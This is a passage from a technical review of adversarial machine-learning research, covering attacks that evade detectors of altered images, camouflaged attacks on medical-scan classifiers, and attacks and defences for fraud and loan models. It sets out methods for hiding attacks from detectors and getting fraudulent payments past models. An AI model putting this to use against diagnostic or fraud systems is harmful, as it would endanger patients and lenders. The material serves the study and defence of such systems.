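Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. They considered attackers who knew nothing about the detector, everything about it, or its design but not its parameters. They measured how large a change the attacker needed to make to an image, rather than setting a limit in advance.

Attacks designed with full knowledge of the detectors defeated all ten. Five detectors made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two made them noticeably harder only on simple images. The table shows how much larger the average change to an image had to be to defeat four of the detectors.

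| Detector | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | 10% | under 5% |
| Separate discriminator | 13% | under 5% |
| Kernel density | 86% | no protection |
| Dropout uncertainty | 80% | about 400% |

The changes that beat the kernel density and dropout defences were barely visible on digits and invisible on photographs. Beating dropout on photographs took five times the change needed to fool the unprotected network, but that network was so easy to fool that the larger change was still invisible.

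Kernel density detection failed on photographs even when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. In 80% of cases, the attacked photograph had a higher density than the original, which made it look more normal. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even against attackers who knew nothing about them, because the developers had tested them on weak attacks. One discriminator, attached to a middle layer of the network, detected 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against a stronger attack, it detected 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of clean images.

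Another detector caught attacks on images of digits by picking up faint grey marks in the black border around the digit. Ordinary attacks left these marks, which clean images don't have, but an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. Retinal photographs and many X-rays also have black borders, so a medical detector could earn a high score in the same way.

Maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares whole groups of images, could not distinguish 100 attacked images of digits from clean ones, or even 10,000 attacked photographs from clean ones, although the attacker had not tried to evade it. This is discouraging for an insurer hoping to use the test to audit a clinic's scans.

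Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on dropout uncertainty failed. They added the detector's score to the attack's objective in the obvious way, but the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. The score varied on such a different scale from the rest of the objective that the search couldn't balance the two. When they dropped the score and looked for changes that worked on average across many random dropout settings, 98% of attacks succeeded. A failed adaptive attack may therefore reflect a poor attack rather than a robust defence. The same result weakens the case for the noise-based radiology detector, whose developers regarded the difficulty of adapting to random noise as a strength.

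Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. An attacker who trained a copy of the extra-class defence on different data from the same source still succeeded 98% of the time. For the kernel density defence, an attacker could build a working substitute with 5% of the training data. Attacks on the dropout defence also worked on a separately trained network 90% of the time, because a change that works across random settings of one network tends to work on another.

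### Random transformations, ensembles and purification

Later defences altered the input at random, combined several models or rebuilt the image, but they also scored lower in subsequent tests. Mahmood and colleagues examined nine defences published from 2018 onwards. Their attacker had no access to a defence's parameters, but could query it and train a substitute model on its outputs. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence. Four of the nine alter the input at random and three use several models, so at least two of the random defences and one of the multi-model defences fell below that mark. Mahmood and colleagues also describe an earlier study that combined several weak defences to try to make a strong one, but a white-box attacker defeated the combination.

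*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) analyses an ensemble that had looked strong even against attackers with full knowledge of it. The ensemble draws on 72 image transformations, such as flipping, rotation, blurring and compression, and trains a separate model on the images each one produces. Its designers hoped that an attack on one model would fail on the others.

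Liao and colleagues first built ensembles using only reversible transformations, such as flips and rotations. They attacked a single member, reversed its transformation and gave the resulting image to the whole ensemble. PGD attacks prepared this way fooled the other members 59.71% of the time on average, and the ensemble's accuracy fell to 32.64%. The members had learned the same classification task from the same images, and transforming those images did not make their errors independent.

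Ensembles based on transformations that lose information, such as compression and filtering, kept around 50% accuracy under PGD. Adding more models or switching between voting and averaging made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that the lossy transformations provide most of the protection. This may overstate the transformations' effect, because the researchers could not project a change back through a lossy step and so used weaker attacks on those ensembles. Some of the extra accuracy could be due to the weaker attacks.

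Tests of diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then reconstructs it, show how far a defence's measured robustness can fall even when the defence doesn't change. Li and colleagues collected tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and added their own. DiffPure's accuracy on clean images was about 90% in all of these tests.

| Adaptive test of DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
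|---|---|
| Approximate gradient (BPDA) | 81.4% |
| DiffPure's developers | 71.3% |
| Best earlier outside test | 51.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 45.8% |

All of these attackers took the purification into account, but they differed mainly in how well they calculated the gradient. DiffPure removes noise in dozens of steps, and following the gradient through all of them takes more memory than most computers have, so earlier testers used shortcuts. Li and colleagues found a way to calculate the full gradient and averaged it over more random draws. Increasing the effort further did not lower the accuracy, which suggests that 45.8% is close to the true figure, at least for attacks of this type. It is almost the same as the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in 2017, though with a different network and attack. Li and colleagues' own purifier was 4.4 percentage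 points more accurate than DiffPure on average.

### Why ordinary attacks on scans stand out

All of these experiments used everyday images. There was some reason to expect different results on scans, because Ma and colleagues had found attacks on medical images far easier to detect than attacks on photographs. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2020) tried to explain this difference and used the explanation to hide the attacks. Yao and colleagues published an extended version in 2023, with a full proof and tests on three-dimensional scans.

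The proof concerns the last layer of features before the diagnosis. The model multiplies each feature z_i by a weight for each diagnosis and adds up the results to get a raw score:

$$l_0 = \sum_i w_{i0} z_i, \qquad l_1 = \sum_i w_{i1} z_i$$

Here 0 stands for healthy and 1 for diseased. The model then converts the raw scores into probabilities p₀ and p₁, which add up to 1. An attacker who wants a healthy scan read as diseased lowers the loss J = −log p₁. Calculus gives the effect of each raw score on this loss:

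$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial l_0} = p_0, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial l_1} = p_1 - 1$$

A feature affects the loss through both scores. Adding the two effects, each multiplied by the matching weight, gives a gradient of (1 − p₁)(w_i0 − w_i1), because p₀ equals 1 − p₁. During an attack, this gradient changes in size but keeps the same sign. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.2 for healthy and 0.7 for diseased has a gradient of −0.495 when the model gives a 1% probability of disease and −0.005 when it gives 99%. The attack tries to raise the feature in both cases.

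PGD keeps taking full-sized steps long after the diagnosis has changed, even though the gradient becomes a hundred times smaller, because it uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. The factor 1 − p₁ is common to every feature, so it does not change the sign. The attack raises all the features that favour disease and lowers all those that favour health, whereas a real diseased scan probably shows only some of these changes at once. The attacked scan therefore has a combination of features that few real scans have.

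The proof shows which way the attack pushes the features, but not how far. Yao and colleagues measured the distance by trying to raise the features as much as possible with a budget of 1/256. In a late layer of a ResNet-50, the average feature value rose more than fivefold for retinal photographs, from 0.375 to 2.048, and 39% for CIFAR-10 photographs, from 0.19 to 0.264. This comparison favours the attack on retinal images because they have 64 times as many values to alter. However, in the 2023 version, the researchers also found medical features easier to move than those of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

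### Hiding an attack among normal scans

If features are this easy to push out of the normal range, an attacker can also push them back in. Yao and colleagues call their method the hierarchical feature constraint. It starts by describing where the features of clean scans with the desired diagnosis normally lie, as a set of bell-shaped clouds in each layer of the network. It then adds a penalty to the attack's goal for straying from the nearest cloud:

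$$J_{total} = J + \sum_{l} \frac{\lambda_l}{2} \, (f_l - \mu_l)^{\top} \Sigma_l^{-1} (f_l - \mu_l)$$

In layer l, f_l denotes the scan's features, μ_l the centre of the nearest cloud, Σ_l that cloud's spread, and λ_l the strength of the penalty. Each term is λ_l times the squared Mahalanobis distance that a detector would measure.

A single feature with a standard deviation of σ shows what the penalty does. The attack now pushes the feature outwards with a force of (1 − p₁)(w_i1 − w_i0), and the penalty pulls it back with a force of λ(z_i − μ_i)/σ². The two balance when

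$$z_i - \mu_i = \frac{\sigma^2 (1-p_1)(w_{i1}-w_{i0})}{\lambda}$$

The factor 1 − p₁ no longer cancels, because the penalty does not contain it. With σ = 1, a weight difference of 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the two forces balance 2.5 standard deviations from the centre when the model gives disease a probability of 50%, and 0.05 standard deviations from it at 99%. As the probability of the wrong diagnosis rises, the penalty becomes the stronger force and pulls the feature back towards the centre of the cloud. In a real network the attacker can't move each feature freely, but the same two forces apply.

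Yao and colleagues tested the attack on about 220 retinal photographs and 320 chest X-rays that a ResNet-50 had diagnosed correctly. The attacker knew the classifier's parameters but nothing about the detector, not even its type. The table shows results for PGD at ε = 1/256, first without the penalty and then with it. The middle column gives the share of attacks caught when the detector is allowed to wrongly reject 10% of clean images.

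| Detector | Retina, AUC | Retina, attacks caught | Chest X-ray, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.4% → 73.4% | 98.6% → 13.2% | 100% → 82.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% → 4.2% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| LID | 99.6% → 73.2% | 98.6% → 35.5% | 100% → 49.1% |
| SVM on features | 99.8% → 23.1% | 99.5% → 0% | 100% → 5.8% |
| Neural network on features | 100% → 58.6% | 100% → 8.2% | 100% → 33.7% |
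| Dropout uncertainty | 61.9% → 35.9% | 9.1% → 0% | 49.2% → 26.2% |

With the penalty, the attack still changed 99.5% of the retinal diagnoses and 90.9% of the chest diagnoses. The kernel density detector had an AUC of 73.4%, but it caught only 13.2% of attacks while rejecting 10% of clean scans, so it did little better than rejecting scans at random.

The results on 1,486 brain CT scans from a partner hospital were similar. The Mahalanobis AUC fell from 100% to 0% and the kernel density AUC from 100% to 61.5%. The brain scans were also the easiest to attack. Yao and colleagues think this is because a three-dimensional scan has more values to alter, in line with Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 argument. When they halved the scans' resolution in each direction, the classifier became noticeably more robust.

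Earlier adaptive attacks mostly targeted one detector at a time. On retinal photographs, an attack designed against the kernel density detector lowered its AUC to 51.6%, lower than the new method did, but left the neural network detector's AUC at 95.0%. A hospital running both detectors would have caught most of those attacks. The new method weakened all the detectors together, so running several helps less against it. Yao and colleagues also compared the new method with attacks that imitate the features of a chosen clean scan. Those results are less reliable, because five figures given for one of these attacks on retinal images are identical to the five given for another on chest X-rays, which looks like a copying error.

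The penalty worked less well on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, even with a budget eight times as large, the neural network detector's AUC fell only from 99.8% to 87.3%. On chest X-rays, it fell from 100% to 31.8% between the same two attacks. Ma and colleagues' finding therefore reverses once the attacker adapts. Because medical features are easy to move, attacks on scans are easy to detect unless they are designed to evade the detector, in which case they are easy to hide.

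These experiments favour the attacker in one respect, because Yao and colleagues trained the trainable detectors only on attacks without the penalty. A hospital that knew about the method could train them on hidden attacks as well, though an attacker could then adapt again.

### When an attacked scan looks too normal

An AUC of 4.2% is in one sense better for the defender than an AUC of 50%, because the scores still separate attacked scans from clean ones: an attacked scan almost always gets a lower suspicion score than a clean one. The Mahalanobis detector measures distance from the average clean scan, and the penalty had pulled the attacked scans closer to that average than nearly all clean scans, so they varied less than real patients' scans normally do.

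A two-sided test could exploit this by flagging scans that are unusually close to the average as well as those unusually far from it. Reversing the score would give an AUC of 95.8% against these attacks, but the reversed detector would miss ordinary attacks, so the test would need both thresholds. The false alarms would have to be split between the two thresholds, so a detector that may reject 10% of clean scans could, for example, reject the 5% furthest from the average and the 5% closest to it.

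A two-sided test would probably catch the attack as published, but an attacker who expected one could aim for an ordinary distance instead of the smallest possible one. Carlini and Wagner had already done something similar in 2017. Their penalty against kernel density stopped applying once an image looked more typical than half of the training images, so nothing drew it closer to the centre. Reversing the score also doesn't help where the AUC is already near 50%, as it was for LID on chest X-rays.

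### Attacks without the classifier's parameters

Few outsiders would have a hospital model's parameters, so Yao and colleagues ran a second test in which the attacker knew only the type of network and had to train a substitute model. They raised the perturbation limit to 4/256 and used BIM, which applies FGSM repeatedly. The table shows results for ResNet-50.

| | Retina, plain | Retina, hidden | Chest X-ray, plain | Chest X-ray, hidden |
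|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses changed | 83.2% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Kernel density AUC | 98.7% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Mahalanobis AUC | 100% | 9.1% | 95.4% | 85.9% |
| LID AUC | 99.5% | 68.0% | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| Neural network AUC | 100% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 79.5% |

The penalty that helps the attack hide from detectors also makes it fail more often. The attack still disabled most of the detectors on retinal photographs. It worked poorly on chest X-rays, where the Mahalanobis detector kept an AUC of 85.9%. With VGG-16, another standard network design, however, the Mahalanobis AUC on chest X-rays fell from 89.2% to 8.6%, and the attack still changed 88.9% of diagnoses.

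The test favoured the attacker by training the stand-in on the same images as the hospital's model. This is realistic only when the hospital's model was built on public data rather than a private archive. An attacker with different images would probably be worse at both changing the diagnosis and imitating normal features.

### A defence that claims to withstand adaptive attacks

Three of the researchers behind the hidden attack, Yao, He and Zhou (2021), also proposed a defence against it in *Medical Aegis*. They call it the first defence to deal successfully with strong adaptive attacks on medical images. It relies on a weakness they had noticed in their own attack method. With a budget of 4/256, an attack could raise the average feature in the last layer by 481%, but in an early layer by only 7%. Early features stay close to the pixels, so small changes to the pixels have little effect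 on them.

Medical Aegis has two parts. The first compresses the scan as a JPEG, which removes some of the fine detail that attacks use. Compression at a stronger setting than the final system uses cut the possible rise in the last layer from 481% to 54%. The second part is a set of neural network detectors, one for each diagnosis, that examine both early and late features. Yao and colleagues trained them against attacks aimed at the detectors themselves, a form of adversarial training that leaves the diagnostic model unchanged.

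They tested it against attackers who knew every parameter of the model and the detector and could change each value by up to 16/256. The detector alone had an AUC between 90.2% and 92.7%, and adding compression raised this to between 98.7% and 100%. Detection depended on the early features. A version that used only an early layer scored 99.9% against a fully informed attacker, while one that used only the deepest layer scored 41.9%. The diagnostic model's score on clean scans fell only slightly, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

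These are the best adaptive results reported for any of the medical defences here, but they come from the developers' own tests, and two details suggest that the true figures are lower. The first is that, on retinal photographs, the full system's AUC was 92.3% against the fixed Carlini-Wagner attack, lower than against any of the adaptive attacks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this drop and suspect that the detector has overfitted to adaptive attacks. But an attacker who knows about the defence can still choose a fixed attack if it works better, so the adaptive attacks in the test were not the strongest available.

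JPEG compression raised the AUC from about 91% to nearly 100%, but some of that improvement could be gradient masking, because compression is the only step whose gradient the attacker had to approximate. DiffPure seemed to keep 81.4% accuracy when testers approximated its gradient, but 45.8% when they calculated it in full. The approximation may be quite good for JPEG compression, which is much simpler than DiffPure. The figure of 90% to 93% for the detector alone does not have this problem, because the attacker could calculate the detector's gradient exactly.

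Compression also helped older detectors, though less than their AUCs suggest. Against the hidden version of PGD at 16/256, compression raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUC on retinal photographs from 5.2% to 82.0%, but the detector still caught only 24.7% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

### Two detectors from October 2026

Recent detectors do worse than Medical Aegis against attackers who know about them, although their tests use everyday images. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector to protect models that match images to text. The detector compares an image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects, then checks whether the pattern of matches looks normal and stays stable when the image is slightly shifted or blurred.

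Against fixed attacks, the AUC was between 97.0% and 99.9% with their main network. Against attacks that took the detector into account, it averaged 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, which has somewhat larger photographs. The older detectors based on density, distance and dimensionality averaged between 64.8% and 75.2% in the same test. The Mahalanobis detector scored 69.3% and 73.2%, which is surprisingly high given that it scored close to zero in the medical experiments. Everyday photographs may be harder to disguise, as the CIFAR-10 results of Yao and colleagues suggest, or these attacks may have been less effective.

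A detector that examines a model's internal features stops working when the operator replaces the model, because the new model's features mean something different. In *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), by the same two researchers, reusing the old detector without adjustment gave an AUC of 0.30, worse than guessing. Their method keeps the part of the detector that compares features across layers and trains a small adapter to translate the new model's features for it. A hospital that updates its diagnostic model every year would face the same problem.

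All the final tests used attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector, with a budget of 8/255. GraphRectify's average AUC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new model. At its standard threshold, GraphRectify correctly classified 70.8% of images as clean or attacked. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 9%, so the operator would depend almost entirely on the detector.

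Even these figures may be too high. The AUC was 0.836 against FGSM, which takes one step, and 0.912 against the most thorough attack, which takes a hundred, even though a longer search should be at least as good at evading the detector. Some of the single-step attacks may have failed to fool the classifier and so looked more like clean images. But the longer attacks may also have used their extra steps to increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer instead of making the image less suspicious, since every attack weighted the two goals equally. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call for tests with stronger adaptive attacks.

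## Tests of financial models against adaptive attacks

An adaptive attacker who wants a loan has to fool the model while satisfying the lender's validity rules, and cannot edit every field. Attacks that ignore these limits mostly produce records that the lender's software would reject, so a test that uses only these attacks can make a weak model look safe. Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench in 2026 to measure how misleading such tests can be.

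### Obeying the rules during the attack

FraudBench uses four datasets, which are a widely used set of card transactions, 590,540 online payments (IEEE-CIS), 1.34 million Lending Club loans and 1.3 million simulated card payments (Sparkov). It tests a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages these two with logistic regression. The main attack is a version of PGD for tabular data, with ten steps and ε = 0.1. The benchmark first rescales each numerical field to a standard deviation of 1, so the attack can change a value by up to a tenth of a standard deviation.

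Zeng and colleagues ran this attack on the neural network in several ways. In the simplest, the attacker ignores the rules, and a validity filter then removes every record that breaks one. In another, the attacker knows the rules and repairs the record after each step. In a third, the attacker also repairs the record but can change only the fields that a real applicant or fraudster could edit. The table gives the average number of attacks that changed the model's prediction and satisfied the rules.

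| Attacker | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Obeys the rules | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Obeys the rules, some fields frozen | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, the main repair an attack must make to obey the rules is to the monthly instalment. If the attack lowers a $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months to $9,500, the instalment must fall from $332.14 to $315.54, a change the attacker can easily make. The network's PR-AUC fell from 0.308 on unaltered loans to 0.105 under attack, whether or not the attack obeyed the rules. Since a fifth of the loans defaulted, a random ranking would score about 0.20. A score of 0.105 is close to the lowest possible and means the attacked network was ranking defaulters as safer than borrowers who repaid.

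Freezing fields raised the number of valid successes from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3 because it made every success valid and prevented hardly any. Without frozen fields, only 73.2% of the attacks that changed a prediction were valid, so about 2,830 changed a prediction in all, nearly the same as the total with frozen fields. The rest were probably invalid because the repair fixed the instalment but didn't enforce every other rule, such as the one that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total, whereas an attacker who leaves the credit bureau's fields unchanged can't break rules about them.

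On IEEE-CIS, freezing fields did protect the model. The attack lowered the PR-AUC from 0.433 to 0.079 without freezing, but only to 0.412 with it. Zeng and colleagues explain that this model gets most of its information from fields that a fraudster can't edit, including the payment company's own risk features, while the loan model depends heavily on what applicants report, such as income and loan amount. A lender could therefore learn a lot about its exposure by checking how much of its model's accuracy comes from fields the applicant fills in.

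The 4.3 is probably too low, though. The benchmark stores each category as a row of 0s with a single 1, so a card brand might be (1, 0, 0). With ε = 0.1, the attack can change this to (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) at most, and the repair then sets the largest value to 1 and the others to 0, which restores the original brand. The rule-obeying attacks on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov could therefore never change a category, although real fraudsters choose which merchants to use. Fraudsters can also change some frozen fields indirectly by switching to another stolen card, as in the simulations by Melo and colleagues.

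The Lending Club total may overstate fraud because it includes any changed prediction. Some of the 2,832.3 could be sound loans that the attack made look risky, which no applicant would want. A valid record can also be implausible, as in Dyrmishi and colleagues' example of a slightly higher income that no longer fits the applicant's job or declared expenses.

### Why clipping did not help

Zeng and colleagues then compared three defences. They used the attacks with frozen fields on datasets with rules that the altered records had to obey. The anonymised card transactions have no such rules. The table gives the PR-AUC under attack.

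| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card transactions | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Clipping at three standard deviations did not improve the score on any dataset, and simple arithmetic explains why. Let z be a field's value in standard deviations from the mean and δ the attacker's change. Then

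$$|z| \le 2.9 \ \text{ and } \ |\delta| \le 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{clip}(z+\delta) = z+\delta$$

Clipping at 3 standard deviations does not change an altered value that stays within that limit. If payments average $80 with a standard deviation of $60, the attacker can change a $100 payment to $106, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, while clipping affects only payments above $260. In data that follow a bell curve, 99.6% of values lie within 2.9 standard deviations of the mean, so a shift of this size keeps them within the limit. A limit of one standard deviation would still allow the full change for 63% of values, and it would destroy much of the information the model needs.

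Clipping even seems to have done harm on Sparkov, where the score fell from 0.501 to 0.326, probably because clipping hides how large an unusual payment is.

### The ensemble's unexplained scores

The ensemble's results are not reliable, either on the card transactions, where it appears to be excellent, or elsewhere, where it appears to be nearly useless. The benchmark's main attack needs a gradient, so it cannot run on XGBoost, one of the ensemble's three members. Zeng and colleagues list rule-obeying versions of this attack only, and do not explain how they ran one on the ensemble.

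The ensemble's scores are also puzzling. On IEEE-CIS, freezing fields left the neural network with 0.412 but the ensemble with 0.030, slightly worse than a random ranking. An attack that can barely affect one member should not ruin the average of all three, unless the other two are far more vulnerable or the attack was different. The ensemble scored 0.063 in a separate test with Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradient and here ignored the rules. It would be surprising if an attacker limited by frozen fields did more damage than one without those limits. Until someone explains the procedure, the ensemble column should not be compared with the others.

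The ensemble's lead on the card transactions probably has little to do with robustness, because the main attack changed none of the undefended network's predictions there. Zeng and colleagues kept a tenth of the data and tested on a fifth of that, so the test set contained only about ten frauds. The undefended network's score also varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.262.

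The Square Attack results also show how filtering afterwards can mislead a bank choosing a model. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network scored best under attack (0.109) and XGBoost worst (0.037). After the validity filter, XGBoost scored best (0.548) and the network worst (0.432). But the network had scored 0.433 on unaltered payments, so the filter had removed almost all of the attack's effect, and the second ranking mostly reflects how well the models perform without an attack.

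### Adversarial training and the price of an attack

Adversarial training scored highest among the neural network's defences on the three datasets with rules. The largest gain was on Lending Club, where the score rose from 0.105 to 0.316. This result calls for caution because it is slightly above the undefended network's 0.308 on unaltered loans. The extra training examples may have improved the model in general. The model may also have learned to recognise traces of this particular attack, as seems to have happened in the tests by Niewzwaag and colleagues. The developers trained and tested with the same attack at the same strength. Lunghi and colleagues warn that training against one type of change typically gives no guarantee against another.

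Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three runs may be too few and that their budget does not measure what an attack costs. That budget lets the attacker change every editable field by a tenth of a standard deviation, as if each change were equally easy. Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts and gave each change a cost, with the maximum costs adding up to 100. Disguising the network connection cost 3, faking the location 4, changing the time up to 18, changing the amount up to 26, and replacing the card and all its details 49. These values are illustrative, but they describe a fraudster's choices better than a single ε does. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) also counts what each successful attack is worth, so an attacker might spend more to get a large payment through than a small one.

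### Adding rules to obstruct the attacker

A lender could add more rules if the existing ones do not stop an attacker who knows them. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) tested this on 4,000 Lending Club applications in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. Ordinary PGD made their neural network misclassify 22.2% of the applications, but every altered record broke a rule. After the team repaired the records with a solver, the network no longer misclassified any of them.

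The MoEvA2 attack uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with copies of the real application, combines and randomly alters them, and keeps the versions that do best on three goals: a low predicted risk, a small change and few broken rules. To measure rule-breaking, it turns each rule into a penalty. For example, a rule that a must not exceed b becomes max(0, a − b), which is zero when the record complies. MoEvA2 found a valid record that fooled the neural network for 97.48% of applications, and one that fooled a random forest for 41.51%.

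The defence adds yes-or-no fields, each computed from a pair of important original fields. An added field is "yes" if exactly one of the two original values is at or above its average. The lender trains the model with these fields and rejects any record in which they do not match the originals. If income and loan amount were such a pair, an attacker who moved the income across its average would also have to flip the added field. The table gives MoEvA2's success rate when the attacker knows about the added fields and rules.

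| Defence | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial training | 82.0% | 3.9% |
| Added rules | 80.4% | 19.7% |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.8% |

The added rules also reduced the success rate of a gradient-based attack from 9.85% to zero, but they may hinder attack programs more than real applicants. The lender's software calculates the new fields from the applicant's income and loan amount, so they always match. An attack program could also recalculate them after every step, as the FraudBench attacker does with the instalment. The new fields have no usable gradient, so the drop to zero could well be another case of gradient masking.

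The random forest results are more encouraging, although the developers generated the training examples with the same attack they used for testing. More than three quarters of the attacks on the neural network still succeeded when both defences were used together.

### The bank-transaction tournament

In 2023, Zaytsev and colleagues described a contest in which 58 attackers and 42 defenders worked on a loan-default model, instead of relying on a fixed list of methods. An attacker could change ten of a customer's transactions, which was at most about 3% of the history because each customer had at least 300.

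In the first phase, the attackers had access to the model. The organisers' sample attack, which inserted ten transactions from an extreme customer of the opposite class, left the model with an AUC of about 0.69. The best attackers lowered the AUC to 0.25, so the model usually rated a customer who later defaulted as safer than one who did not. Zaytsev and colleagues estimate from the pace of submissions that someone who obtains a bank's model might need only about two weeks to break it completely.

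The ten best participants on each side then faced one another without seeing the opposing models. These attacks lowered the AUC by only about 0.05 on average, and some had almost no effect.

The organisers later tested the leading methods more systematically. At each of ten steps, their attack tried 1,000 replacements and kept the one that most reduced a particular model's performance. They then gave the altered histories to all the models. The table shows the AUC without an attack, after attacks prepared on a plain neural network, after attacks prepared on plain boosted trees (decision trees trained one after another to correct earlier errors), and on average over seven attacks.

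| Model | No attack | Prepared on network | Prepared on trees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.704 | 0.396 | 0.692 | 0.555 |
| Network with subsampling | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.711 | 0.708 |
| Boosted trees | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.378 | 0.598 |
| Five tree models | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.535 | 0.683 |
| Tree models with filter | 0.753 | 0.756 | 0.716 | 0.741 |

Each attack did severe damage to the model it was prepared on but almost none to a different type of model. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that the most effective defence is to hide the model. That conflicts with the image experiments, in which secrecy helped little because attackers could train a good stand-in. The results may differ because some stand-ins are more similar to the real model than others. When the organisers used a stand-in close to the real model, ten changes lowered the AUC by up to 0.4, but with a stand-in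 of a different design, the effect was close to that of random changes. Many banks use boosted trees, so attackers could guess the type of model even if a bank kept it secret.

Subsampling, the organisers' baseline defence, averages scores over random samples of transactions. It raised the AUC under the network attack from 0.396 to 0.705, even though each sample kept most of the planted transactions. The attack must therefore have depended on an exact combination or order of transactions, which the sampling disturbed.

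Only one of the seven attacks was prepared on the subsampled network, and it was weak. It lowered that network's AUC to 0.698. The plain network's AUC was still 0.661 under the same attack, compared with 0.334 under a similar attack prepared on the plain network itself. Subsampling did worse on a second dataset, where the model predicted which customers would leave the bank. Five changes prepared on the plain network lowered the subsampled network's AUC from 0.764 to 0.593. Customers' histories in this dataset averaged about 100 transactions, so each change had a larger effect.

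The winning team submitted two of the defences in the table. Its average of five tree models gave only a quarter of the weight to the two models that used changeable features, but attacks on those two could still reduce the AUC to 0.535. A model that used only unchangeable features had an AUC of 0.688, which no attack under these rules could reduce. It would have outperformed the five-model average in that test, but it would be less accurate when there is no attack.

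The team's other defence, which filters out suspicious transactions, had the best average, 0.741, and did not reduce performance on unaltered histories. On the second dataset, five changes prepared on boosted trees cut the plain trees' AUC to 0.338, while the filter kept an AUC of 0.776. However, the team had trained the filter on a selection of the attacks, and none of the seven attacks was designed to evade it. An attacker with a copy of the filter could discard every candidate it flags and choose from the rest of the 1,000. Fursov and colleagues' discriminator, a similar defence, had already failed against some plausible replacements not designed to evade it.

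### Fraudsters who learn from refusals

A card fraudster finds out after each payment whether it went through, but few tests reproduce this feedback. Tournament attackers prepared their changes in advance. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a fraud benchmark for AI agents that spend money, also fixes its evasive attacks in advance and leaves adversaries who adapt to the defence for future work.

*FRAUD-RLA* simulates a fraudster with a stolen card using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program is given some fixed details of the card, chooses the fields it controls, such as the amount, and submits the payment. It gets a reward of 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if not. It starts with no training data and has no access to the card's past transactions.

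The detector combined a classifier with a statistical filter that rejected payments with values among the most extreme 10% in the training data. The experiments show that a fraudster can learn to get past the filter, but not how much it helped, because every experiment included it. The table gives the share of payments that went through, first over 300 attempts and then over 4,000.

| Data | Fields out of reach | Random forest | Neural network |
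|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | None | 15% → 75% | 72% → 89% |
| Simulated | All card and terminal history | 24% → 28% | 79% → 97% |
| Card transactions | None | 87% → 91% | 87% → 93% |
| Card transactions | Three quarters | 46% → 64% | 88% → 96% |

On the simulated payments, the random forest had a recall of 82% on ordinary fraud and the neural network 81%, so a bank that compared them only on past fraud would have had little reason to prefer either. Against a fraudster who could not control the history fields, the random forest let through 28% of payments and the neural network 97%.

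Fields that the fraudster can't control protected the random forest but not the neural network, so they help only if the model uses them well. The results for real card transactions are less informative, because the researchers chose at random which anonymised fields the fraudster could control. The number of attempts is also a practical obstacle, because at a success rate of 46% a fraudster would have about 160 of the first 300 payments refused, and each refusal could mean a blocked card.

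### Making falsification unprofitable

*Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMER, a system whose defence relies partly on the money or time it takes to falsify a field. GAMER chooses at random which fields to use, so a fraudster may waste that money or time on a field the detector ignores. It calculates the probabilities from a game in which the fraudster decides which fields to falsify and the detector decides which to use.

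A simplified case shows the principle. Suppose that falsifying a field costs c and brings in g if the detector uses the field, which it does with probability p. The fraudster loses money on average when

$$p\,g < c$$

If making an account look older costs a fraudster $30 and success is worth $100, the detector can remove the incentive to do so by using account age less than 30% of the time. It can use a field more often if that field is expensive to falsify. The payment company that supplied the data had seen fraudsters respond to costs in this way, as over 60% of them stopped buying new accounts when prices rose.

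Using fewer fields makes a detector less accurate on unfalsified records, so GAMER combines such a detector in an ensemble with a conventional model that uses every field. GAMER statistically tests whether the two models agree, which indicates whether someone has falsified the transaction, and then relies on the model better suited to it.

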